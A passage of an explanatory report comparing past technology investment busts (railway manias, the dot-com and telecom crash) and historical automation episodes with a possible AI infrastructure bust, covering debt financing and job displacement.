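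On 18 September 1873, the big New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had halted. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln lists 1873 and 1877 among the downturns in which railroads dismissed workers, so the job losses reached people who ran the trains as well as those who laid the track.

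As in Britain, the financial collapse came before most of these job losses, but the gap was much shorter. A plausible reason is that British companies could keep collecting from shareholders after prices fell, whereas American companies depended on new loans, which stopped. Two episodes are not enough to prove a rule.

The American slump is usually dated from October 1873 to March 1879, which makes it longer than the contraction that began in 1929. But prices fell further than output, and some economic historians think production recovered much sooner. The distinction may not have meant much to workers whose employers cut their wages. In July 1877, nearly four years after the panic, workers on the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad went on strike against another pay cut. The strike spread to much of the country, around 100 people died, and President Hayes sent federal troops.

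### Who got the blame

The strikers blamed their employers, but in California many people blamed Chinese workers. The Central Pacific, which built the western part of the first transcontinental line, had recruited in China to break a strike by its crews. According to the National Park Service, it employed 7,000 Chinese workers in 1865 and 11,000 by 1868. After the line was finished in 1869, these workers had to look for work elsewhere, and during the slump they competed with white workers for fewer jobs. The Workingmen's Party of California, founded in 1877, campaigned to drive them out. In 1882 Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years.

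NPR connects this law to the turmoil after the panic. But Californians had been passing laws against Chinese immigrants since the 1850s, so the slump probably strengthened an existing movement. Hardly anyone in that movement had lost a job because of locomotives. They were competing for scarce work, and they turned on other workers instead of the bankers who had financed the boom.

Farmers and their allies founded the populist People's Party in 1892, 19 years after the panic of 1873, and called for the government to take over the railroads. Farmers were angry about high freight charges, falling crop prices and scarce credit. They objected to the power of railroads that had survived the crash, so the panic was at most a distant cause of their revolt.

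### The track that stayed

The British public kept most of the benefit that shareholders had paid for. By 1850 the country had more than three times as many miles of railway as in 1843, and the new lines remained after their shares fell. Revenue per mile returned to its 1845 level in 1856, when the network was three and a half times as long. Passenger numbers rose from 322 million in 1870 to more than 1.1 billion in 1900, according to UMass Dartmouth. By 1891, according to Leunig (2006), the average person in Britain took the train every other week.

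Investors also came back in the 1860s, and Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that this second boom added about as much track as the first. In the United States, Ahamed estimates that the Panic of 1873 delayed the network's growth by about five years, and new construction booms followed in the 1880s and 1890s. This history is one reason Perez treats a crash as a stage in a technology's spread rather than its end.

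Losses varied by type of investor. Odlyzko finds that hardly any British railways went bankrupt, because Parliament limited how much they could borrow. Holders of guaranteed or preference shares, which paid a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders received anything, did well if they could wait. Ordinary shareholders did badly, though the index did not return to its 1849 low for the rest of the century.

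### How far the comparison with AI goes

The railway cases support only part of the forecast for AI. They suggest that shares can fall first and construction jobs later. They provide almost no evidence on whether job losses to the technology itself would follow, because railways took over one kind of work and created much more. AI systems can already do tasks in many occupations at once, so far more people could lose their work to AI than coachmen did to the railways.

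Building AI infrastructure probably employs a smaller share of workers than building the railways did. Navvies dug the British lines mostly with shovels, pickaxes and gunpowder, so a large part of the money went on wages. Much of the money for an AI data centre goes on chips, which a small workforce makes, largely in Taiwan. Ahamed puts expected spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3% of American GDP, compared with 7.3% of GDP for British railways in 1847. The end of the railway mania seems to have put 3% of British men directly out of work, but even a complete halt in AI spending would be unlikely to do the same to 3% of American workers. Job losses could still spread through falling share prices and bad loans.

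The AI boom's financing has become more like that of the railway manias. Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits, which made the boom less vulnerable than either mania. Ahamed argues that competition is now pushing them to borrow through bonds, private lenders and separate companies set up to hold the debt. A company spending its own profits can keep building when its share price falls, but one that needs new loans every year is closer to the position of the Northern Pacific. Its construction workers might have weeks of warning instead of the two years that British navvies had.

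An AI bust would also leave different assets behind than the railway bust did. Iron rails wore out on busy lines, but the routes, with their bridges, tunnels and embankments, lasted for generations. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips can make old ones uneconomic before they fail. British railways took eleven years to earn as much per mile as they had in 1845. By that point in an AI bust, a chip bought at the top of the boom would be due for its second replacement. If investors refused to pay for replacements, the supply of computing could shrink while demand was still catching up, whereas Britain's railway network kept growing. The buildings, power lines and grid connections would last much longer, and a company that bought them cheaply could install newer chips.

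## What did the dot-com crash do to automation and jobs?

The dot-com crash cut spending on internet technology for about two years and put many of the companies selling it out of business, but the public kept adopting it. The first people to lose work were mostly those who built or sold the equipment. Travel agents and newspaper staff lost jobs to the internet mainly in the years after the crash, and these losses were small next to the other job losses of the time.

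### From boom to slow recovery

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite passed 1,000 in July 1995. It rose 86% in 1999, according to Goldman Sachs, and peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114.11. The Dow lost only 27% over the same period, the Associated Press (2013) reported. Internet start-ups had been paying their bills by selling new shares. When buyers disappeared, many ran out of cash within months.

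Telecom companies spent far more than the start-ups. Congress had opened the American phone market to competition in 1996, and new companies rushed in. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom and bust make sense only in light of changes in regulation and technology, which left demand forecasts highly uncertain. The forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. An early 2002 article from the Dallas Fed reports that companies laid about 39 million miles of fibre-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, at a cost of $90 billion.

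Most of the new cable ran between cities. Connections into homes stayed slow, so customers could not create the traffic that investors expected. New equipment could also send about 100 times as much data down each strand. With five times as many miles of fibre, potential capacity grew around 500-fold in four years, while demand grew about fourfold. By April 2001 companies were using less than 3% of the long-distance network. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. A company that had borrowed expecting the 1999 price now had to sell almost seven lines to raise the same amount.

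Phone companies stopped ordering equipment, and equipment makers cut jobs. Nortel announced 49,000 layoffs in 2001, more than half its workforce, and Lucent announced about 45,000, or 40%. Layoffs announced by the 13 large firms on the Dallas Fed's list totaled about 273,000 worldwide by late November. In the United States, employment at telecom equipment makers fell at an annual rate of 17.8% between January and October, compared with 0.3% at companies providing phone and data services. As with the railways, most people who ran the network kept their jobs at first, and the losses were concentrated among those who supplied its construction.

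The wider recession was mild. It lasted from March to November 2001, and output fell by less than half a percent. But employers kept cutting staff long after it ended, even as output recovered, a pattern called a jobless recovery.

| Event | Date | Months after the Nasdaq's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 40% below its peak | November 2000 | 8 |
| Recession begins | March 2001 | 12 |
| Recession ends | November 2001 | 20 |
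| Nasdaq reaches its low | October 2002 | 31 |
| Unemployment peaks at 6.3% | June 2003 | 39 |
| Payrolls reach their low, about 2.7 million below the 2001 peak | August 2003 | 41 |
| Payrolls regain their 2001 peak | Early 2005 | Almost 60 |

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 recovered even less. In early 2007, before the next recession, it was still 1.6 percentage points below its 2000 peak. It had fallen far enough to count as mass displacement, so the remaining question is whether technology caused the fall.

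### Why productivity rose after the crash

Productivity growth sped up after the dot-com crash, even though business spending on computers, software and communications equipment fell in 2001 and 2002 and many economists expected productivity growth to slow as well. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, and 2.8% a year from 2000 to 2006.

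The three Federal Reserve economists broke this growth down with a standard piece of accounting:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + growth in multifactor productivity

Multifactor productivity is whatever the first two terms leave unexplained, including better technology and better management. In the late 1990s, information technology more than accounted for the speed-up, partly because firms bought more of it and partly because chip-makers became much more productive. After 2000 both contributions shrank, and the extra growth came mainly from multifactor productivity in industries that did not make computers or software.

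Productivity gains also shifted between industries. Growth in durable-goods factories, wholesale and retail trade, and finance sped up after 1995 and slowed after 2000, although the two trade sectors still did well. Construction, utilities, non-durable manufacturing and the information sector, which includes telecoms and newspapers, did the opposite.

One explanation is that firms were finally learning to use what they had bought in the boom. If so, the industries that had invested most in computers by 2000 should have improved most afterwards, but Oliner and colleagues found no such link. Comparing the decade to 2005 with the years before 1995, they did find that industries that used computers heavily in 1995 had pulled ahead by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year. So computers did bring gains, but the gains began before the crash and lasted through it.

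The productivity J-curve suggests a subtler version of this explanation. After the crash, firms did less reorganising and training, which official output figures leave out, so measured output per hour rose even if people worked no better. When Oliner and colleagues added an estimate of this hidden investment, productivity grew faster in 1995–2000 than in 2000–06, the reverse of the official figures. They inferred the hidden investment from spending on computers, but a separate series that other researchers had built from different data also slowed sharply after 2000.

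The economist Robert Gordon's explanation was "savage cost cutting and layoffs" after profits collapsed. To test this, Oliner and colleagues ranked 60 industries by how much profits as a share of value added had changed between 1997 and 2001. From 2001 to 2004, hours worked grew about 2 percentage points more slowly in the half whose profit share had done worse than in the other half, and productivity grew about 3 points faster. The relationship held after they allowed for changes in demand, earlier trends and how much each industry used computers.

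Cost-cutting of this kind works only once. Oliner and colleagues warned that it was an unlikely source of future productivity growth, but their central estimate of trend growth was still 2.25% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts actual growth at 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2018, which suggests that cost-cutting, or some other temporary cause, mattered even more than they thought.

Some of the cost-cutting was probably automation. NPR cites research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, disappear mostly around recessions. But managers can also maintain output with fewer people for a while by asking the rest to work harder. So after an AI bust, rising productivity and weak hiring would be poor evidence that AI had replaced workers.

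### The jobs that the internet took

Travel agents are the clearest case of an occupation that the internet displaced. Delta Air Lines capped the commission it paid agents in 1995, Expedia and Travelocity opened their booking sites in 1996, and in March 2002 Delta stopped paying a standard commission. The United States had about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 70,000 in 2010. The cause of this decline is harder to isolate because it overlapped with the crash and with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which reduced travel and left airlines desperate to save money. Online booking let airlines sell tickets without agents, and their losses pushed them to make the change sooner.

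Newspapers shed most of their staff later. Employment in newspaper publishing fell from 412,000 in January 2001 to 174,000 in September 2016. Newsrooms held up longer than the rest of the business. Their steepest losses came during the next recession, seven or more years after the Nasdaq's peak, as the number of journalists fell from about 55,000 in 2006 to about 41,500 by 2010. People still wrote the articles, but websites such as Craigslist took the classified advertising that had paid their wages. Newspapers' income from classifieds fell from almost $20 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in 2009. Video-rental clerks lost their jobs later still. Blockbuster had about 9,000 shops at its peak in 2004 and went bankrupt in 2010, after customers had turned to films by post and then online.

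These jobs lasted partly because few households could do much online in 2000, when hardly any had broadband. About half had it by 2007. The crash may have helped broadband spread, since buyers of bankrupt networks paid a fraction of what the networks had cost and could sell capacity cheaply and still make money.

Travel agencies lost roughly 54,000 jobs in ten years, and newspapers lost 238,000 in nearly sixteen. Together, those losses equal about 0.2% of American payroll employment in 2001. The internet changed many other jobs and eliminated some that are harder to count, but its direct effect on particular occupations fell far short of mass displacement.

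### Computers or Chinese imports?

Factories account for most of the jobs lost after 2000. American manufacturing employed about 17.3 million people in mid-2000 and 14.3 million at the end of 2003, a larger drop than in total payrolls. Part of the drop was linked to investment, as makers of computers and electronics, the industry closest to the bust, cut about 500,000 jobs between 2000 and 2004. But furniture, clothing and textile factories, which had nothing to do with the internet boom, were also closing.

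Many American factories were competing with China, which joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. A year earlier, Congress had ended the annual votes that could have sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2016) found that employment fell most in the industries where that threat had been greatest. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that rising Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That total includes about 560,000 factory jobs lost to direct competition, as well as jobs at suppliers and at local businesses that depended on factory wages.

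In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2015) tried to separate the effects of trade on jobs from those of computers. They measured how much each local labour market competed with Chinese goods and how many of its workers did routine tasks that computers could take over. They could compare the two effects because the two kinds of exposure were concentrated in different places. Places exposed to imports lost employment overall, especially in manufacturing and among people without degrees. Places exposed to computers lost routine jobs, but other jobs grew and total employment did not fall.

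This is good evidence that imports reduced employment more than computers did in those years, but the method compares places with one another, so it misses any effect that was the same everywhere. It is therefore likely to miss more of the effect of software, which reaches every town, than of imports such as cheap furniture, which hit only a few. The effects of trade and automation are also hard to separate. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) found that European firms facing more Chinese competition adopted more information technology, so some of the jobs lost to computers may have been lost because of imports.

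Most of this research appeared more than a decade after the crash. In 2003, an economist could see that factory jobs were disappearing and productivity was rising, which looks very much like automation, but had no reliable way to tell how much of this automation had caused.

### Why lenders survived

The crash wiped out $8 trillion of stock-market wealth by late 2002, but no major American financial institution defaulted. In *International Financial Risk Management*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan (2002) presented this as a sign of a more resilient economy. The institutions avoided default largely because people had bought internet shares mainly with their own money, so few lenders shared the loss.

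Telecom companies, however, had borrowed more than $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001, according to Greenspan. Lenders had thought the loans prudent because the companies could always repay them by selling more of their highly valued shares. That protection disappeared when share prices collapsed, just as the companies' income was falling short. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reported during the crisis that telecom companies owed $650 billion and had defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest networks, went bankrupt in July 2002.

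Banks absorbed the losses because they had more capital than in earlier decades and had passed many of the loans on to insurers, pension funds and other investors. Greenspan partly credited newer instruments, including credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. In 2008, similar instruments helped spread panic when mortgages went bad, so their success in 2002 showed only that they could handle losses of that size.

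Greenspan also pointed out that homeowners had kept spending by borrowing against their houses. The Federal Reserve had made that easier by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% at the start of 2001 to 1% by mid-2003. The recession was mild partly because households took on mortgage debt, and the crisis of 2008 grew out of that kind of debt.

The historical record points to the same difference between shares and loans. Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* summarises research by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor on 17 advanced economies since the Second World War. Of the 37 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, 7 involved a financial crisis, compared with 11 of the 18 that followed a bubble in both shares and houses. Fast growth in credit made a crisis more likely, particularly alongside a housing bubble.

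### How companies are paying for AI

The AI build-out in 2026 depends much more on borrowing than the internet start-ups did, but its largest borrowers are far stronger than the telecom companies of 2000. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for the build-out by October, about five times the total for 2023. Telecom borrowing averaged about $250 billion a year at its peak, or nearly $500 billion in today's money. The $680 billion is probably an undercount, because the Federal Reserve's measure leaves out one category of private deals (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

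The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) puts this year's bond sales at about $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Since late 2024, the big cloud companies have added $365 billion of debt, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Few telecom companies in 2000 had comparable earnings growth to support their debt. But the cloud companies no longer earn enough to pay for what they are building. Moltzen reports that Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter to September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment.

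A company that promises to rent a data centre for years does not always have to record the promise as debt, but it still owes the rent even if it loses its customers. According to Moltzen, the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees of this kind. EconoTimes reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies' total exposure, including their ordinary debt, is just over $4 trillion.

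Private credit funds also lend directly to data-centre developers, using money from insurers and pension funds. These investors usually cannot withdraw their money overnight as bank depositors can, so a run is less likely. But banks also lend to the funds, so they still bear some of the risk. In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, the newsletter writer Patrick Feeley (2026) worries about the collateral because AI hardware loses value quickly. By contrast, lenders that seized telecom networks in 2002 got cable that would work for decades.

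**Some suppliers funded their own customers.** Lucent had promised around $8 billion of financing to companies that bought its equipment. When one of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and the money it had lent. Similarly, in September 2025 the chip-maker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. Buying shares in a customer is safer for the financial system than lending to it, because a struggling customer doesn't have to repay shareholders. But the investment still makes demand look stronger than it is. Wang and Chen treat such circular financing as a reason to watch for a credit bubble if it grows large.

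In 2000, telecom companies stopped building soon after investors refused to buy more of their shares and bonds. Matt Brill, an Invesco bond manager, suggests in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that bond buyers may decide whether building continues this time. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reports that companies have already had to offer higher interest rates to sell all their AI debt. Wang and Chen observe that households have not borrowed heavily to join the boom, which is the most reassuring difference from 2008. An AI bust would hit lenders harder than the dot-com crash did, but it would probably need a second weakness, such as badly exposed banks or falling house prices, to become a crisis on the scale of 2008.

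## Has automation ever displaced workers before the crash?

Machines were taking over people's work years before the British crises of 1825 and 1837 and the American crash of 1929. But the displacement was usually slow or small, and there is no good evidence that it caused any of these crashes.

### The handloom weavers

When English factories began spinning cheap cotton yarn in the 1780s, they created work for the people who wove it into cloth, mostly at home on handlooms. Weavers' earnings rose so much in the 1790s that historians call the period their golden age. Robert Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings helped end the golden age. The more a weaver earned, the more money a power loom saved, which made it worthwhile to develop machines that would otherwise have been too inefficient to use.

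The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that cotton handloom weavers earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, a little over 8 in 1820 and a little over 6 in 1830. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers' purchasing power fell by less. Acemoglu and Johnson write in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. According to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), the weavers' decline persuaded the economist David Ricardo to abandon his belief that machinery always benefits workers.

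Power looms cannot explain most of the early fall in weavers' wages, because Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820 and about 240,000 handloom weavers. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and after 1815 discharged soldiers joined an already crowded trade. The number of power looms grew quickly only later, to about 55,000 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833.

Most weavers kept working for lower pay. A commentary in Diplomatic Courier explains that the new factories needed few people to mind the looms, and that the economy created few other well-paid jobs until the railways grew rapidly in the 1830s. The number of people weaving by hand fell from more than 200,000 in 1833 to about 43,000 in 1850. Handloom weavers made up about 4% of British workers in the 1820s, so their ruin mattered nationally, but it would hardly have shown up in an employment rate.

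Their pay had therefore collapsed well before the crisis of 1825, but most of them left the trade after it. The crisis had other causes. British investors had bought bonds and mining shares from newly independent Latin American states, as well as bonds issued in the name of Poyais, a country that did not exist. Banks had lent freely during the boom, and dozens of them stopped paying depositors when it collapsed in December. The crisis then made the weavers' poverty worse. In April 1826, during the slump that followed, crowds in east Lancashire smashed about 1,000 power looms in four days.

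Textile machinery contributed to the crisis of 1837 by raising demand for raw cotton. That demand encouraged a speculative boom in American cotton land, which British merchants and banks helped to finance. The boom ended when credit tightened and cotton prices fell, not because weavers had lost wages.

### Engels' pause

The weavers' losses came during a longer period in which British workers gained little from industrial growth. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%. The table gives Allen's annual growth rates.

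| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen breaks this growth down much as Oliner and colleagues did for the years around the dot-com crash, but with land in place of workers' skills. For 1800–1830, capital per worker contributed 0.13 points a year, land per worker −0.19 and efficiency 0.69, which add up to 0.63. Land's contribution was negative because more workers shared the same fields. Efficiency accounted for all of the growth, and workers had hardly any more capital.

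In Allen's model, wage growth paused because new technology made capital more valuable. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to more than 40% in the middle of the 19th. Property owners invested part of those profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, wages grew along with output.

Automation might lead to a crash through the same mechanism. If income moves from people who spend most of it to people who invest it, more money goes looking for investments, and some of it may end up in unsound ones like the Poyais bonds. Allen does not make this argument, and in the model savings go into productive capital. The timing cannot test it either, because Britain had financial crises in 1793, 1797, 1810, 1825 and 1837, so a process that lasted 60 years was bound to precede one of them.

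Economists also disagree about whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark estimates that workers' incomes rose faster than output per person, though Allen finds his estimates unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers and employers face different prices. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a mill owner may pay wages that are worth more cloth but buy no more bread. In that case, expensive food caused much of the harm that Allen attributes to technology. Crafts concludes that this period is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology sharply reducing labour's share.

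### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England lost work more directly. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers adopted them faster. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot, and unrest spread across 45 counties. The protests were named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

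In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys, then compared the locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil to predict where machines would be. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and in Britain it grew less well on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. If heavy soil affected unrest only through the machines, the difference in riots between the two kinds of parish measures the machines' effect.

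By this method, each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simple comparison that adjusts for other differences between parishes. The higher estimates cannot be literally right, because multiplying them by the average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish gives more riots than took place. They are probably too high because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3 riots.

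The method would fail if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riot for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and earlier unrest, but this check is weak because there was so little unrest before 1830. Winter unemployment gives some independent support. In 1834 it was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, with no such difference in summer.

The effect of machines on riots was about a third as large in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

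None of this had anything to do with a financial crash. The riots came five years after the crisis of 1825 and seven years before the one in 1837. Farm labourers were too poor to own shares or owe much to banks, so their losses did not threaten lenders or investors.

### "Technological unemployment" in the 1920s

The United States in the 1920s looks like a more promising example, because people were already arguing about machines and jobs when the stock market crashed. The number of tractors on American farms grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to 920,000 in 1930. Factory output rose strongly from 1923 to 1929, while the number of factory workers barely changed. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised speech to cinemas in October 1927, owners began to dismiss the musicians who accompanied silent films. Most of these musicians, who numbered about 20,000, lost this work within a few years.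 Their union paid for newspaper advertisements against "canned music".

By 1928 economists and politicians were discussing "technological unemployment", and a Senate committee held hearings on joblessness that winter. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in a 1930 essay that he had first given as a talk in 1928. Isador Lubin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, interviewed about 750 laid-off workers in three cities and found that many were still out of work and many others had taken lower pay. But overall unemployment was only about 3% in 1929, so this was early displacement at most.

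The Depression changed the argument because people could now blame machines for the unemployment of millions. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. The previous winter, a movement called Technocracy had won wide publicity for the idea that machines were making the existing economic system unworkable. In 1940 President Roosevelt was still telling Congress that the country had to find jobs faster than invention took them away.

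Automation did not cause most of this unemployment. It would not have cut output on its own, yet output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. The cause is harder to identify later in the decade, because output regained its 1929 level while unemployment stayed high. War orders and conscription then brought unemployment below 2% by 1944, even though factories had kept their machines.

Some people at the time argued that machines had also caused the crash, by raising profits while leaving workers too poor to buy what the factories made. But consumer spending grew until 1929, and most economic historians blame the depth of the Depression on bank failures, the gold standard and the Federal Reserve's failure to respond.

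The argument is a little stronger for farming. Tractors replaced horses, so land that had grown horse feed could grow crops for sale. The extra crops helped keep prices low, which made it harder for farmers to repay their loans. More than 5,000 banks closed between 1921 and 1929, mostly in small farming towns, and others entered the Depression weak. But the farmland boom had collapsed in 1920, before most of the tractors arrived, so in farming the financial bust came first. In the wider economy, displacement preceded the crash but contributed little to it.

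### The telephone operators

In 1920, a telephone operator connected nearly every American call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators made up about half the workforce of AT&T, then the country's largest employer, and most were young women. Mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, had existed for decades. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to adopt it. The company did not begin recommending it for large cities until 1917. By 1930, 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials, and the company converted its last exchanges in 1978.

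After two or three years of preparation, however, engineers could switch an exchange in minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the different dates of these switches to measure how automation affected workers. Using census records for 2,845 smaller cities, they compared changes in the 261 that had switched by 1940 with changes in the rest. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch.

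Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers traced them using family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city automated were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those who were over 25 at the start were 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women still working, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

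Younger women who came after them did better. Automation removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Yet the share of this group with any job rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. More of them worked as secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and more worked in restaurants. The estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so it does not quite rule out, at the 95% level, a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

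The recovery also depended on the state of the economy. In cities where the first years of the Depression were harshest, young women's employment did fall after automation. Businesses that might have hired them as typists presumably had no work to offer.

The automation of telephone switchboards had nothing to do with the crash of 1929. AT&T automated them mainly to cope with its growing network, and operators were well under 1% of American workers. Many operators also expected to stay only briefly, and in some offices 40% left each year.

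### The missing case

Job losses can bring down a financial system only if lenders or investors depend on the people losing work. Farm labourers earned too little for that, and handloom weavers became poor over two decades, which gave shopkeepers and landlords time to adjust. The cinema musicians come closest to a rapid loss of skilled, relatively well-paid work, but they were only about one worker in 2,400.

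The record contains no case in which a technology quickly displaced large numbers of well-paid workers and a crash followed. Such workers do much of a country's spending and owe much of its mortgage debt, which is why some people now fear that AI could cause a crash by replacing them. The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against this, because it could mean either that the mechanism is impossible or that no technology has yet spread fast enough through well-paid jobs. Most American cinemas installed sound within about four years, whereas AT&T took six decades to replace its switchboards. If AI spreads through offices as fast as sound spread through cinemas, these cases will be a poor guide to whether job losses or a financial correction comes first.

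## Does a bust speed up automation or slow it down?

An AI investment bust could bring job losses forward by pushing employers to save on wages, or delay them by weakening the companies that sell AI. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary recessions, in which the makers of labour-saving technology were not in financial trouble themselves, though the 2001 recession is a partial exception.

### Routine jobs in American recessions

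Jaimovich and Siu's work suggests that automation removed routine jobs in the United States in bursts, rather than gradually as economists used to assume. NPR reports that 88% of the fall in the share of Americans employed in these jobs between 1990 and 2017 came during recessions or in the months immediately before or after them. The three recessions of those years lasted 34 months in total. Even counting a full year before and after each one, a steady decline would have put less than a third of the losses in those periods.

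The timing of the job losses does not show what caused them. Construction and factory jobs count as routine work, and they decline in most slumps with or without new technology. It is harder to explain why so many of these jobs never came back, but Chinese imports are part of the reason after 2001.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct evidence in nearly 100 million online job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared metropolitan areas that the Great Recession of 2007–09 hit hard with areas that it hit less. In a hard-hit area, adverts became about 5 percentage points (16%) more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer skills and other cognitive skills.

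Employers can be choosy when many people apply, which could explain the increase in job requirements without any new technology. But most of the increase remained in 2015, when most measures of the local job market had recovered, and the firms that raised their requirements early were the ones that kept them high. Hard-hit areas also began to adopt more personal computers than other areas after the recession, and firms that invested more in equipment were more likely to raise their requirements.

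The effect on workers depended on the kind of routine job. In production work, layoffs jumped in the hard-hit areas and employment stayed low for years. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs in those areas did not decline relative to the same jobs elsewhere, but employers asked for more skills and paid somewhat more. Since AI is aimed mostly at office work, this is a mildly reassuring precedent for the number of office jobs, though not for clerks who lack the new qualifications.

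Hershbein and Kahn compared different places, so they could not measure how much the recession sped up automation in the country as a whole. The job adverts they studied show what employers wanted, which may differ from whom they hired.

### Why firms would wait for a slump

A firm may wait for a slump to adopt a machine that would save it money. In a model by Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), switching to a new technology uses up resources that could otherwise produce goods. A day that staff spend reorganising therefore loses the firm more sales in a boom than in a slump, when there are fewer customers. Workers face a similar choice, since they give up less by leaving a job to retrain when jobs are scarce and pay is poor.

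Adoption and retraining therefore cluster in downturns. This deepens the downturn, because people and money leave production just as output is falling, but it also spreads the new technology sooner. When Kopytov and his co-authors fitted the model to American data, they found that the share of routine jobs would have reached its post-recession level by 2012 even without the Great Recession. In the model, the recession brought job losses forward by a few years at most and did not add to them in the long run.

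Hershbein and Kahn list other explanations from earlier research. Managers may turn their attention from growth to costs when sales stop rising. Layoffs may also be easier to justify in a bad year. The least productive firms close, leaving room for new ones that use the latest technology. All of these would apply to AI, but the last one works slowly, because entrepreneurs have to find funding after a crash.

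### The evidence from other rich countries

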